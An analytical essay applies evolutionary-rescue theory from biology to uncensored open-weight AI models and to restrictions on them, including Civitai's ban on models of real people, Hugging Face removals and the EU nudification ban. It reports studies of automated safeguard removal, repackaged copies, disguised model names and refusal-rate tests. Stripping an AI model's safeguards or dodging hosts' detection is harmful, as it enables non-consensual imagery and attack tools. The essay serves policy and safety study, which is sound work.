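The rescue formula also assumes that evading copies succeed or fail independently. If ten copies each have an independent 10% chance of lasting, the chance that at least one lasts is about 65%. If all ten came from the same method and a host's detection tool caught either all of them or none, the chance would be 10%. With two methods and five copies from each, it would be 19%.

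Because the model fails in this way, counting variants overestimates the chance of rescue. The 192 models from one producer might amount to a handful of separate attempts. A better estimate would count the distinct ways of evading the restriction and include the chance that each works. Differences between the copies still matter for other risks, such as attracting no users, so the right number usually lies between the number of methods and the number of files.

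Correlation can also weaken the restriction, because if a host overlooks one method, every variant made with it gets through. The same method may then defeat the restrictions on several model families. When there are only a few methods, successes are therefore fewer but larger, which makes the outcome more uncertain.

### Users and restrictors make choices

The formula gives the evading type a fixed advantage that comes from surviving the restriction. But users of AI models also care about speed, language, writing style and ease of installation. An evading variant may spread because it is good at programming, even among people who never ask it for anything harmful, or it may disappear because a better model comes out. In the moderate case, the evading type grows by 5% a generation, so a newer model that drew away 6% of its users each generation would end the recovery.

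The chance of rescue can therefore rise or fall. One fix is to split the growth rate into a part due to the restriction and a part due to everything else, and let the second part vary over time. Estimating the second part would require data on ordinary variants from the same period, because a rise in the use of evading variants means little if the whole family is growing.

Developers and hosts of AI models can learn from their failures, unlike antibiotics. The closest biological case is an enemy that also evolves, like the virus in the seed-bank experiment. Schwartz and colleagues found that nearly all the bacterial mutations that became common in infected cultures affected a cell-surface polymer that the virus attaches to. The virus's common mutations were mostly in the genes for the tail it uses to attach. The changes in the two populations were less closely linked when the bacteria had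 a seed bank.

A model can include learning by letting r and s change in response to the spread of evading variants. Suppose a host improves its detection until the evading type in the moderate case shrinks by 1% a generation instead of growing by 5%. The recovery then fails if the improvement comes in time and evaders don't find a new method. Learning makes rescue less likely only where the restrictor can still act, for example when a host updates its searches or a developer strengthens the next release.

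Restrictors also have to decide what to research. *A theoretical examination of the relative importance of evolution management* (McClure and Day, 2014) compared developing new drugs with slowing the evolution of resistance to existing ones, and found that slowing resistance tends to be more effective, all else being equal. This suggests that hosts and developers should consider how to prolong restrictions that still work, in addition to inventing new ones, though the size of the effect can't be assumed to carry over from drugs to software.

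### Diffusion and arms races

The biological model needs so many changes to fit AI models that the biology may not be needed at all. People adopt useful software, tell others about it and drop it when something better appears. Economists and sociologists have long studied this process as the diffusion of technology. Adoption typically follows an S-shaped curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Laufer and colleagues found S-curves in the growth of the ten largest model families on Hugging Face. The contest between restrictors and evaders also looks like an ordinary arms race, in which each side studies the other and responds.

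The objection is partly right. The U-shaped curve isn't unique to evolution, since two competing products would produce the same curve if a ban hit one and the other kept growing. Diffusion models also explain things that the rescue formula leaves out, such as the faster growth of applications, which 10a Labs linked to easier installation. They don't require heritable change, so they can handle a banned file that simply reappears on another site. Once evading variants are common, random loss hardly matters, so a diffusion model is adequate and has fewer unknown quantities.

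Unlike bacteria, people can plan ahead, and arms-race accounts describe this better than the biological model does. A maker can save copies before an announced ban takes effect, and a host can keep its detection method secret until many evading variants depend on the same weakness.

A rescue model adds an account of the period when evading variants are rare or don't exist yet. A standard diffusion model starts with a product and estimates how quickly people adopt it, whereas a rescue model estimates the chance that a suitable variant will appear in time and survive its first few generations. It predicts that similar model families under the same restriction can end up differently by chance, and that evasion becomes more likely with more independent attempts, though each additional attempt adds less. It also predicts that a faster decline mainly prevents rescue by new variants. An arms-race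 account could fit any of these results, but it wouldn't predict them without similar equations.

The repaired model with directed variation predicts that, if restrictions provoke evasion strongly enough, those of intermediate severity should last longest. Kuosmanen and colleagues propose looking for the equivalent pattern in bacteria by comparing rescue rates across doses, without measuring the mutation rate directly. A similar test for AI models would need many comparable families under restrictions of different severity, and the date each evading variant first appeared. Without those dates, researchers couldn't tell whether the restriction provoked a variant or the variant already existed.

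## How much variation do open models already contain?

In their diversity experiment, Ramsayer and colleagues made diverse and clonal cultures of the same size from the same stock. They started eight populations from different clones, let them evolve separately for 30 days (about 100 generations) and then pooled them. They used samples of this pool as the diverse cultures and grew single clones from it separately to make the clonal cultures. They then treated ten cultures of each kind at each of three doses of streptomycin. Between 60% and 80% of the diverse cultures survived, compared with 40% of the clonal cultures.

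Even the clonal cultures probably contained some resistant cells by the time the antibiotic arrived. Mutation makes about one cell in 3.94 billion resistant, and a culture of this volume can hold 4 to 10 billion cells, so one to three resistant cells would be typical. A single cell that doubled every 40 minutes could refill the culture in about 21 hours, well within the 53 hours of the experiment.

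The diverse cultures had on average more than ten times as many resistant cells, but their survival rate was at most twice as high. Under the rescue formula, 40% survival implies an average of about 0.5 successful resistant cells per culture. Ten times as many should have saved more than 99% of the diverse cultures, but their observed survival rates imply an average of only 0.9 to 1.6 successful cells per culture. The extra resistant cells may have been concentrated in a few cultures, or many may have belonged to lineages that grew poorly. Counting resistant cells therefore overestimated survival, and counting evading AI models could do the same.

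### Tracing descent through labels

A model's page on Hugging Face has a set of labels, one of which can name the model it came from. Laufer and colleagues downloaded the labels of all 1.86 million public models and built the family trees from the ones that named a parent. They then used the labels as a substitute for DNA. They counted the terms in each model's labels, gave more weight to terms that are rare across the site, and scored the similarity of two models from 0 (no terms in common) to 1 (the same terms in the same proportions). Two other similarity measures led to the same conclusions.

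They measured mutation one trait at a time. For a parent and its child, the mutation rate is

1 − (number of values both have) / (number of values either has).

If the parent supports languages A, B and C and the child supports B, C and D, they share two of the four languages, so the rate is one half. A model has only one licence label, so the rate for licences is either 0 or 1. The average rate was 15% for licences and 23% for tasks, such as translation or image generation.

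These rates are very high by biological standards, but they describe labels entered by people or software. The labelling may partly explain why siblings resemble each other more than they resemble their parent, since siblings can share a label naming that parent, which the parent itself lacks. The method also misses any model whose maker did not record where it came from. A child's description is about half as long as its parent's on average, and about 30% of derived models have descriptions that mention automatic generation.

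### Licences loosen down the family tree

Licence labels are the best-documented example of variation relevant to a restriction. Laufer and colleagues ordered the 20 most common licences so that changes usually went from earlier licences to later ones. Seven of the first eight were commercial or otherwise restrictive, and none of the last eight was commercial.

The licence for Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, requires anyone who passes on a modified Gemma model to include the same terms, which forbid certain uses, such as sexually explicit chatbots. When the licence label on a Gemma descendant changes, it most often becomes Apache 2.0 or MIT, two standard software licences with no such terms. Laufer and colleagues infer that pressure towards openness outweighs fear of legal enforcement. Some makers may instead have picked a familiar licence without reading the old one, and the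 data can't distinguish the two explanations.

If the licence changed in 15% of cases at each generation and never changed back, 44% of models would still carry the original licence after five generations. Some of the others would have equally strict licences. A restriction that depends on each maker copying the licence would therefore weaken steadily, even if nobody tried to defeat it.

People can also ignore a licence without changing the label, so counting variants with looser labels misses this kind of evasion. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 52 web applications that used 98 open models without effective safeguards to offer services such as sexual role-play and help with hacking. The licences of 25 of the models restricted commercial use, and 25 of the applications broke such terms.

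### Which variants people download

A family tree counts every model equally, including those that almost nobody uses. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, obtained Hugging Face's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. This removed more than half of the 1.88 million models on the site but only 2.4% of the downloads, so most variants are rarely used.

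Annotators checked the history of the 2,875 models that had ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week, which account for about half of all downloads. Fine-tuned models received 21% of the downloads in this group, models given a further round of general training received 16%, and compressed models received 4%. At least 7% of downloads went to models altered more than once. Derived models therefore make up a large part of what people use, though models altered repeatedly make up a smaller part.

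Compressed models' share of downloads rose from 1.1% in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. Among models created in the year to August 2025, three groups that repackage other people's models accounted for more than 22% of downloads. These figures cover open models in general, most of which have their safeguards intact. Variants that evade safety restrictions therefore use the same distribution system as other open models.

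Licences seem to move in the opposite direction in the download data. Longpre and colleagues found that a falling share of downloads goes to models with open-use licences, while attribution requirements are becoming more common. Laufer and colleagues compared each child model with its parent, whereas the download figures compare the models people chose in different years. Both trends can hold if developers attach more conditions to popular new models and the makers of variants then drop some of those conditions.

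Download counts are only a rough guide to how much a model is used. One download may serve thousands of people through an application, and an automated system may download a model that nobody uses. The records also cover only models that were still public when the researchers collected the data, so they omit variants that a host or maker had already deleted.

### Models without their safeguards

Neither dataset records whether a model refuses harmful requests. To find models that lack safeguards, 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that makers use to advertise them, including terms in Chinese and Japanese, and collected everything published by 15 prolific makers. This produced 17,727 candidates. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted them by their descriptions and rejected about 30% as false matches. The rest were 3,471 original variants, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 merged models and 178 training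 datasets, all published between January 2024 and early March 2026.

At least 1,055 accounts made the originals. Of these, 61% published only one, while 22 accounts made 31% of the originals. Repackaging was far more concentrated, and three accounts made 52% of the copies. The largest, which takes requests from users and has automated part of the work, made 36%. Originals had an average of 2.4 copies each, but one producer's 192 originals had roughly 1,800, more than a fifth of all copies. Without that producer, the average falls to 1.9.

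In November 2025 makers began using a new tool that automated the removal of safeguards. They published about 338 originals a month over the next four and a half months, up from about 89 a month before. Originals from that period make up about 44% of all those in the dataset. The number of makers rose from about 640 to 1,055. Of the people who used the tool, 49% stopped after one model, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning.

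The tool probably doesn't explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, which leaves roughly 150 a month made in other ways, still well above the earlier average. Some makers may have used the tool without mentioning it, since 21% of originals show no sign of how they were made. The counts for earlier months may also be too low, because a search of today's site misses models that have since been deleted.

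The rescue formula would count this increase as new variation, and the models already online as existing variation. But a larger supply did not lead directly to wider use. Of the 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found on GitHub, 109 used models from the producer with 192 originals, while 499 (30%) used another family of models. 10a Labs attributes this lead mainly to the one-command registry, Ollama, which offers that family by default. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

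That is fairly good evidence that ease of deployment matters more than the number of variants, at least for what developers build. However, an older and better-known family would attract more developers even if it were no easier to install. The evidence on what people use is weaker. The applications have about 11,600 GitHub stars (users' marks of interest) in total, an average of seven each, so many may have hardly any users.

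All these counts depend on what makers write about their models. 10a Labs did not measure how many evading models its search missed or how many ordinary ones its classifier wrongly included. It did not search other hosts, such as the Chinese site ModelScope. It also counted repositories (the pages that hold a model's files), so a model uploaded twice counts twice.

### Why the counts differ

Two earlier studies counted the same kind of model and reached different totals. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found 8,608 repositories by September 2025 using a keyword search and filtering rules. Lin and colleagues found 11,598 by July 2025. They built a network of 17,104 models and the datasets used to train them, labelled some as having or lacking safeguards, and trained a classifier to label the rest from their descriptions and connections. This method could identify a model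 with an uninformative description if its maker had trained it on a dataset of harmful material.

Much of the disagreement comes from repackaged copies, as the table shows. Sokhansanj did not separate copies from originals, but at least 4,609 of the repositories contain files in a format that redistributors commonly use and that is designed for ordinary computers.

| Study | Data up to | Models counted | Repackaged or compressed copies | All others |
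|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,182 | 8,164 | 4,018 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | At least 4,609 | At most 3,999 |
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | 8,647 | 2,951 |

Without the copies, the three counts fall between about 3,000 and 4,000. The agreement is partly luck, because the studies cover different periods and use different definitions. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which also finds models made for fiction that may have kept their safeguards. Lin and colleagues included models that never had safeguards, such as GPT-J and the first version of Mistral 7B. Their developers either released them before safety training was routine or left it out, so nobody had to evade restrictions to make them.

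This choice of definition greatly affects measured use. The models Lin and colleagues counted averaged 15,461 downloads, or about 179 million in total. Ten models account for nearly half of that total, and most of the ten are ordinary releases. Sokhansanj tracked 43 million downloads across the whole dataset, only slightly more than the 38 million for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a popular model with its safeguards in place.

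The studies also disagree about how much repackaging matters. 10a Labs argues that a model must be compressed and copied before many developers can use it. Sokhansanj found that compressed models made up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of tracked downloads. Missing labels may explain some of this, because the study counted repositories with no sign of compression as uncompressed. Hugging Face's figures also leave out downloads from other registries, including Ollama. Redistributors probably make models much easier to find and install, but the evidence doesn't show how many extra users they bring.

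### Do evading variants really evade, and do their copies?

A model described as lacking safeguards may still have them, so both earlier studies tested a sample of models. Sokhansanj gave 50 harmful requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80% on average and the unmodified ones with 19%. Lin and colleagues used 55 requests and checked the responses for typical refusal phrases. Models in their evading group answered 69% without such a phrase, compared with 23% for models with safeguards. Evasion is therefore a matter of degree, since many evading variants still refuse some requests and models with safeguards answer some.

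Lin and colleagues also tested the models that the sampled variants came from, which measures inheritance more directly than comparing labels. Compressed copies answered 68% of the requests, against 72% for the evading models they came from, so compression preserved nearly all of the tendency to answer. One merged model answered 58%, between its parents' 85% and 47%. The samples were small, with 12 models for each method, and the results don't show what happens when someone fine-tunes an evading variant for an unrelated purpose.

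### From thousands of variants to a chance of lasting

Suppose a new restriction arrives and each of the 3,471 original variants has a 0.1% chance of lasting. The chance is invented, since nobody has measured it. If the variants succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one lasts is

1 − 0.999^3471 ≈ 97%.

A restriction could therefore stop 999 of every 1,000 variants and still be very likely to fail. If each variant instead had a 0.01% chance of getting past the restriction, the chance of failure would be 29%. On these assumptions, a restriction has to be almost perfect to work against a population of this size.

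Independence is the weakest of these assumptions, since variants made in the same way tend to fail together. If the restriction had a 50% chance of catching every variant at once, and each variant otherwise had a 0.2% chance of lasting, each variant's overall chance would still be 0.1%, but the chance that at least one lasts would be only 50%.

The data suggest several ways many variants could be affected at once. More than half of recent originals came from one tool, so a method that recognised the tool's effects might catch all the models made with it. Variants of the same base model lose users together when a better model comes out. Three accounts produced half of the repackaged copies, so closing those accounts would affect many variants, though copies elsewhere would remain.

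Nobody knows how many independent attempts the 3,471 variants represent. If each maker counts as one attempt, there are 1,055 attempts and a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. If the variants fall into 50 groups whose members succeed or fail together, the chance is 5%.

| What counts as one independent attempt | Number of attempts | Chance that at least one lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Each original variant | 3,471 | 97% |
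| Each maker | 1,055 | 65% |
| Each of 50 groups (invented) | 50 | 5% |

The smaller figures are probably too low, because they give a whole group the same 0.1% chance as a single variant.

Counting the 8,164 repackaged copies as separate attempts would raise the result to almost 100%, but this would be a mistake for most restrictions, because a copy of an unpopular model is also unpopular, and a tool that recognises the original may recognise the copy too. Copies do count as separate attempts when the threat is the loss of a single account or file.

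### Why the formula says little about trained refusals

Trained refusals don't meet the formula's conditions, because thousands of variants already evade them and people still download models that refuse. If even 1% of the 3,471 variants were expected to last, the formula would give a probability of practically 1. It would give almost the same result for a restriction twice as strong, so it can't help anyone choose between the two restrictions.

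In a newly released model family, chance probably matters only for a short period, which limits how far the formula applies. 10a Labs found one maker who used the automated tool on 72 model families in 79 days. Sokhansanj observed that jumps in the number of evading models tended to follow major releases, and suggested that people already have routines for altering each new model. Neither study measured how long a family's first evading variant took to appear, which would be the most useful figure here.

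Trained refusals can fail to prevent variants that evade them and still apply to most of the models people use, so the variants' share of use matters more than whether they exist. When Sokhansanj counted these variants, they made up 8,608 repositories on a site that held more than 2 million models, or about 0.4%. The share is higher among language models alone, since the total includes models for images, sound and other tasks.

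The formula is more useful when a restriction is new and most existing variants do not evade it. For example, removing a model's refusals doesn't protect it from a host's ban, much as resistance to streptomycin doesn't generally protect a bacterium from an unrelated drug. Such a ban would target the 3,471 originals, and the existing variation would consist of the originals that the host fails to recognise.

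Lin and colleagues provide a rough idea of how many evading variants there might be. When they searched models' descriptions for telltale words, they misclassified about a quarter of their labelled examples, some as evading and some as safe. Their network method misclassified about 1%. The number of evading variants in the same population of models could therefore range from a few dozen to hundreds, depending on the method of enforcement.

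## Do the speed and reach of a restriction decide whether it lasts?

A host can ban a kind of model overnight or in stages, and it can act alone or with other hosts. We can't use the rescue formula to compare these choices, because it assumes a single sudden change that affects the whole population. Biologists have studied gradual and partial changes using other mathematical models and experiments on microbes. A population is usually more likely to survive if conditions worsen slowly or if part of its habitat stays safe for a while, but there are exceptions in both cases.

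### Why slow change usually favours rescue

Slow change keeps the population large for longer, so it has more chances to produce a variant that can survive. In the moderate case of the worked example, the original type shrinks by 5% a generation and produces 0.2 new evading copies on average during its decline. If it shrank by 1% a generation, it would produce one on average.

Slow change also lets a population adapt in small steps. Suppose a high dose of a drug kills every cell that lacks two particular mutations, and each mutation arises in one of every 100 million new cells. A culture of a billion cells would contain about ten cells with the first mutation, but only one culture in ten million would contain a cell with both. Suppose instead that a low dose comes first, and the first mutation alone protects against it. The ten cells multiply while the others die, until the culture again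 has a billion cells, all with the first mutation. About ten of them will also have the second, so the culture can survive the high dose. These figures are invented, but bacteria have evolved resistance in this way.

### Experiments with bacteria and yeast

In *Evolutionary rescue from extinction is contingent on a lower rate*, Lindsey, Gallie and colleagues (2013) exposed populations of *E. coli* to rising doses of the antibiotic rifampicin. The dose rose suddenly for 801 populations, at a moderate rate for 270 and gradually for 184. Bell's 2017 review, *Evolutionary Rescue*, reports that very few populations survived the sudden increase and most survived the gradual one, with survival at the moderate rate in between.

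Larger numbers alone could explain this pattern, so the researchers also looked at the survivors' genes. The few survivors of sudden change had a single mutation in one of the genes for RNA polymerase, the enzyme that rifampicin blocks, while survivors of gradual change usually had two or more mutations. The University of Washington's *Mutant champions save imperiled species from almost certain extinction* (2013) describes how the team used genetic engineering to test each mutation on its own. Some helped at low doses but could not save a population at the highest ones.

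The researchers also rebuilt the intermediate stages of a double mutant. The effect of each mutation depended strongly on whether the other was present, and the highly resistant type could evolve only through a particular sequence of less resistant ones. A sudden high dose killed those intermediates before they could acquire the second mutation. A single mutation was occasionally enough to survive the sudden change, but the change blocked the route that most of the other survivors had taken.

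Graham Bell and Andrew Gonzalez of McGill University had earlier tested speed together with migration in *Evolution to the rescue* (2011). A robot tracked more than 2,000 populations of baker's yeast under salt stress for several months. Each population lived in a small well on a plate, with some wells saltier than others. Conditions worsened at one of three speeds. Some populations were isolated, some exchanged cells with their neighbours and others exchanged cells across the whole plate.

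Yeast populations adapted to rising salt within 50 to 100 generations. They did so more often when the salt rose slowly and they had modest contact with other populations. At the edge of the yeast's range, rescue was about twice as frequent with migration as without it, even though only 5% of each population moved per growth cycle.

When the researchers then moved the populations abruptly to a lethal concentration of salt, those that had already experienced worsening conditions survived more often. It is less clear whether migration helped. McGill University reported in 2011 that contact with a population that had already faced the stress made survival much more likely, whereas Bell's review describes migration as having little effect in the final test. In a later experiment, Gonzalez and Bell exposed two species of yeast to salt for eight growth cycles before the lethal dose, but this earlier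 exposure improved survival only in baker's yeast.

AI models may follow the same pattern under a gradual restriction, though this is an inference. Suppose a host first bans certain words in descriptions, later starts comparing uploads with a list of known files, and finally tests how uploaded models behave. Makers could solve one problem at a time while their variants stayed in circulation. If the host introduced all three checks at once, a variant would have to pass all of them immediately. The difference between gradual and sudden restrictions should be smaller for AI models than for bacteria, because half-adapted bacteria cannot avoid the drug, while a person can work on several problems privately and publish only the finished variant.

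### Restrictions that come and go

Marrec and Bank (2023), in *Evolutionary rescue in a fluctuating environment*, modelled a population whose environment alternates between favourable and harsh phases. It grows in the first and shrinks in the second, but a mutant can grow in both. What matters most is how long a harsh phase lasts compared with the time the population can survive one. If no births occur in the harsh phase, that survival time is about

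ln(N)/d,

where N is the size of the population and d is the death rate.

In one example, the population has 90 members and a death rate of 0.1, so it lasts about 45 units of time in harsh conditions. If harsh phases are much longer than that, the first one eliminates the population before a new mutation can save it. If they are much shorter, the population recovers each time and almost certainly produces a rescuing mutation eventually. A population 100 times larger, with 9,000 members, would last only about twice as long, or 91 units.

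A population can also survive a harsh phase and then die out in the next favourable one because few members are left. In the same example, births outnumber deaths ten to one when conditions are good and the population is small. Even then, a population reduced to one survivor has a 10% chance of dying out, and one reduced to two has a 1% chance.

Irregular timing makes rescue less likely when the average harsh phase is too short to eliminate the population, because some phases last longer than average. If the average phase is long enough to eliminate the population, irregular timing makes rescue more likely, because some phases end early.

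In the model, if deaths outnumber births ten to one during the harsh phase, the chance of rescue is almost the same as with no births at all. This suggests that brief interruptions help a population much more than slightly imperfect enforcement does.

Stored AI models survive a ban, so even a very long ban would resemble a short harsh phase in this model. If a host enforced a ban for a year and then stopped, people could upload the old files again. Variants that evade the ban could also accumulate over successive periods of enforcement. By this reasoning, a host should prefer a modest rule that it can enforce continuously to a strict one that it enforces only after bad publicity.

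An experiment with viruses complicates this conclusion. Bell's review describes how Hao and colleagues (2015) raised the temperature for populations of phages. Periodically returning the phages to their original temperature made rescue less frequent, possibly because the breaks interrupted selection for heat tolerance. Breaks don't have this disadvantage in Marrec and Bank's model, where the original type needs them to survive and the mutant grows equally well in both phases. Whether interruptions help therefore depends on whether the population needs time to recover more than it needs continuous pressure to adapt.

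### Banning a model one host at a time

Areas free of a restriction can matter more than how fast the restriction is imposed. In an experiment described in Bell's review, Perron and colleagues (2008) exposed bacteria to rifampicin and added immigrants from a population that had never been exposed to the drug. When there were few immigrants, populations survived more often if the dose rose slowly, but when there were many, every population survived regardless of how fast the dose rose.

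Uecker, Otto and Hermisson (2014), in *Evolutionary Rescue in Structured Populations*, modelled a habitat made of separate patches that deteriorate one after another. The original type can still live in patches that haven't deteriorated, but its numbers fall in those that have. The evading type can grow in the deteriorated patches if they aren't too crowded. Some offspring move between patches in each generation.

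Without migration, rescue is equally likely whether the patches change together or one by one, because each patch has a separate chance of rescue. With a little migration, rescue is much more likely when the patches change one by one. The unchanged patches keep sending original types into the changed ones, where they produce new evading copies. The original types are few enough there that these copies have room to grow.

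Heavy migration can reverse the result. In an example with two patches, all offspring mix and spread evenly over both. The original type halves each generation in a changed patch. Before the change, the evading type is only 1% less fit than the original. The table gives the average number of surviving offspring per evading copy.

| Stage | In the safe patch | In the changed patch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
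| Before any change | 0.99 | No changed patch yet | 0.99 |
| One patch changed, moderate crowding | 1.49 | 0.86 | 1.17 |
| One patch changed, severe crowding | 1.49 | 0.32 | 0.90 |

After the first patch changes, evading copies do better in the second, which is still safe, because fewer originals compete with them overall. They do worse in the first, because originals keep arriving and taking up room. With moderate crowding, the gain outweighs the loss, so the evading type grows by 17% a generation and will almost certainly establish itself before the second patch changes. With severe crowding, it shrinks by 10% a generation.

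In the severe case, a long half-changed period therefore removes existing variation. Before any change, evading copies declined by only 1% a generation, so many could accumulate. On these figures, they would be less than a tenth as common when the second patch changed as they were at the start. If both patches changed at once, the population would still have all the evading copies it started with, and the originals crowding them would disappear quickly.

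Piecemeal change is worse for the population than sudden change only when several conditions hold together. Migration must be heavy, new mutations must be rare, the originals must strongly suppress the evading type, and the evading type must have been nearly as fit as the original beforehand. If crowding doesn't slow the evading type, piecemeal change is never worse. Uecker, Otto and Hermisson found this result only in a fairly small range of conditions.

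If we treat each host of AI models as a patch of habitat, migration between patches is heavy, because copying a file to another site takes minutes. A banned model may also crowd out disguised versions of it while one large host still offers the original, because few users have a reason to look elsewhere and the makers of disguised versions attract little attention. Banning the model on every host at the same time would give those makers the whole audience.

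That is not a good argument for banning an AI model on one host at a time. The population model measures whether the population survives in the end, but a regulator also cares about harm in the meantime. During a piecemeal ban, people can keep using the original AI model on hosts that haven't banned it, and evading variants may be rare then only because nobody needs them.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

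In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people. People could use these models to create sexual images of someone without that person's consent. Civitai was the largest platform of its kind, with 12 to 13 million visitors a month by November 2024, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026).

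Activity before the ban was well measured. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted more than 34,000 models on Civitai labelled as imitating a celebrity, with almost 15 million downloads in total. Of these models, 80% were variants made with a cheap form of fine-tuning. The 2,804 uploaders had shared an average of 12 each, though about half had shared only one.

Ghosh and colleagues instead studied requests on Civitai that offered payment for a model or image. They collected 4,847 requests from October 2023 to January 2025 and confirmed that 323, or about 7%, asked for imitations of real people. Some asked for explicit images, which the site's rules already prohibited.

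Earlier in May, before the full ban, Civitai had stopped people from earning money with content that imitated real people and had made that content harder to find, as reported in 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* attributes the full ban to pressure from payment processors and to new laws in the United States and Europe. Civitai said uploaders would keep access to their models for a short time before it removed them.

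Users responded to the warning by copying the models elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they began organising an archive on the chat platform Discord after the first changes and sped up when Civitai announced the full ban. Hundreds of members downloaded models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, some with software that handled many files at once. They gave the copies generic names and kept an index on a separate site. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, and the reporter found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face.

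The archived files moved to a place where the ban did not apply, which biologists would call dispersal to a habitat that is still favourable. This was mostly not evolutionary rescue, because the models' parameters had not changed. The archivists did adapt the listings by disguising the models' names.

Notice mattered here because it gave people time to make copies, whereas in the biological experiments time matters because it lets populations evolve. If Civitai had removed everything without warning, the archive would probably have been less complete. But a surprise ban would not have removed the copies people already had. They had downloaded the celebrity models millions of times, and Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, point out that users could keep models released before the ban on their own machines and share them privately.

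The ban's narrow reach probably mattered more than its speed. The archivists could move to Hugging Face, a larger host that banned sexual content created without consent but had no rule explicitly forbidding models of real people.

### Did the ban reduce use?

Although 5,000 files survived, people may not have kept using them as before. Someone who could once have found a celebrity model with one search on Civitai now had to know that a separate index existed. 404 Media expected the ban to significantly hamper the making of such images, "at least temporarily". Civitai's earlier decision to stop people earning money from such content should also have reduced the incentive to make new models.

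At most about 10% of the deleted models survived, but use may not have fallen in proportion. If the archivists saved the most popular models first, the surviving models could have accounted for most of the earlier downloads. If they saved whatever they happened to have, and few outsiders found the index, use could have fallen by much more than 90%. The count also covers only the copies that one reporter could trace on one host.

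Measuring the effect would require adding up downloads or newly made images across hosts in the months before and after the ban. No such comparison appears to exist. The download figures from *Deepfakes on Demand* and the requests that Ghosh and colleagues collected both predate the ban.

A later study, *Unmoderated by Design*, measured use directly, but for a different kind of tool. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) put image-editing tools on Hugging Face that recorded users' requests and returned an error message instead of an image. In one week, the tools received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. An AI model classified 73% of them as sexual, and 83% of those aimed to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in a photograph. Only 3.6% involved recognisable people.

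These tools don't need a separate model for each person, because the user supplies a photograph. Even if Civitai's ban had eliminated every celebrity model, it could not have prevented this kind of misuse. Some users may have switched from celebrity models to photo editors, but the study can't show this, because nobody had taken a similar measurement before the ban. Most of the people in the photographs were also not celebrities, so many users may never have wanted celebrity models.

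Bouchaud and Semenzin regard 73% as a lower bound because they did not advertise their tools as sexual. However, every request failed, and some users may have reworded theirs and tried again. If users seeking sexual content did this most often, they would have inflated the count of sexual requests. The researchers removed duplicates but recorded no accounts or addresses, so they could not tell how many people made the requests.

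### What Hugging Face removed in 2026

Hugging Face's content policy also prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access to computers or produce malicious code. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in early October 2026 the company removed a model that its maker had explicitly advertised for cyberattacks. The maker's other models without safeguards were still available in November, and the maker had updated one of them only days earlier. Other makers' models advertised for cyberattacks also remained.

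In July, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having no safeguards. Most of them don't clearly break the policy, because removing a model's refusals doesn't prove that its maker designed it for attacks. Hugging Face did not explain to Stokel-Walker why it had removed one model and left similar ones. It may have removed others that nobody reported, so we can't tell from this one case how often it removes models.

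If a host mainly removes models whose descriptions mention attacks, though, makers can keep the same parameters and write a milder description. The rule would then change models' descriptions more than their capabilities. The number of openly malicious models would fall, so counting only those would overstate the rule's success. This is an inference, but the generic names on the archived Civitai models show that uploaders do disguise their descriptions when they expect removal.

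The image-editing tools had few restrictions. Bouchaud and Semenzin examined the code of popular tools on Hugging Face and found that only 3% checked the images or videos they produced, and none checked the user's request or photograph. They then gave the models behind the nine most prominent image editors a simple request to undress a person in an AI-generated photograph, and seven complied. The researchers shared their findings with Hugging Face before publishing them. According to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026), France's High Commissioner for Childhood referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities, Pharos and Arcom.

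### The EU ban on "nudification" apps

A law can reach many hosts at once. An EU ban on nudification apps has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's announcement, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. Bouchaud and Semenzin describe it as covering AI systems designed to create intimate images without consent, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against creating them. It also covers AI-generated sexual images of children. The ban applies both to the companies that develop the systems and to people who use them to make such images of real people.

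The requirement for safeguards makes this ban broader than Civitai's. A developer can't avoid it just by calling a tool a general photo editor, so it could affect the kind of tool that wasn't advertised for sexual images but mostly received requests for them. But Bouchaud and Semenzin note that critics consider the wording too narrow to cover every harm.

The ban's obligations started on a single day, but the European Parliament had approved it on 16 June, more than five months earlier. Developers need that time to add safeguards, but it also lets other people save models and move services outside the EU, as the Civitai archivists did with much less warning. The law can make public services harder to find and run in Europe, but it can't delete the models people have already saved on their computers.

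The ban is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect. Researchers could repeat the June 2026 tests to see whether more than 3% of popular tools check their output and fewer than seven of the nine leading models comply. They would also need to examine services that have moved elsewhere, because a fall on Hugging Face could simply mean that users had gone to another site.

### Removal after upload sets a level

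Most hosts let people publish a model first and remove it later if it breaks the rules. As long as new uploads continue, this process doesn't reduce the number of prohibited models to zero. Suppose people upload 100 such models a month, and 80% of those already on the site survive each month. If the site has S models this month, next month it will have

0.8 × S + 100.

The number stops changing when it equals 500, because the host then removes 100 models a month and people upload another 100. In general, the stock settles at

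uploads per month / share removed per month.

A site that started with 5,000 prohibited models would have 4,100 after one month, about 1,680 after six and about 810 after a year. The decline would keep slowing and level off near 500, not zero. A site that started with none would rise to the same level. Even a large one-time purge would not change that level, because it only reduces the starting number.

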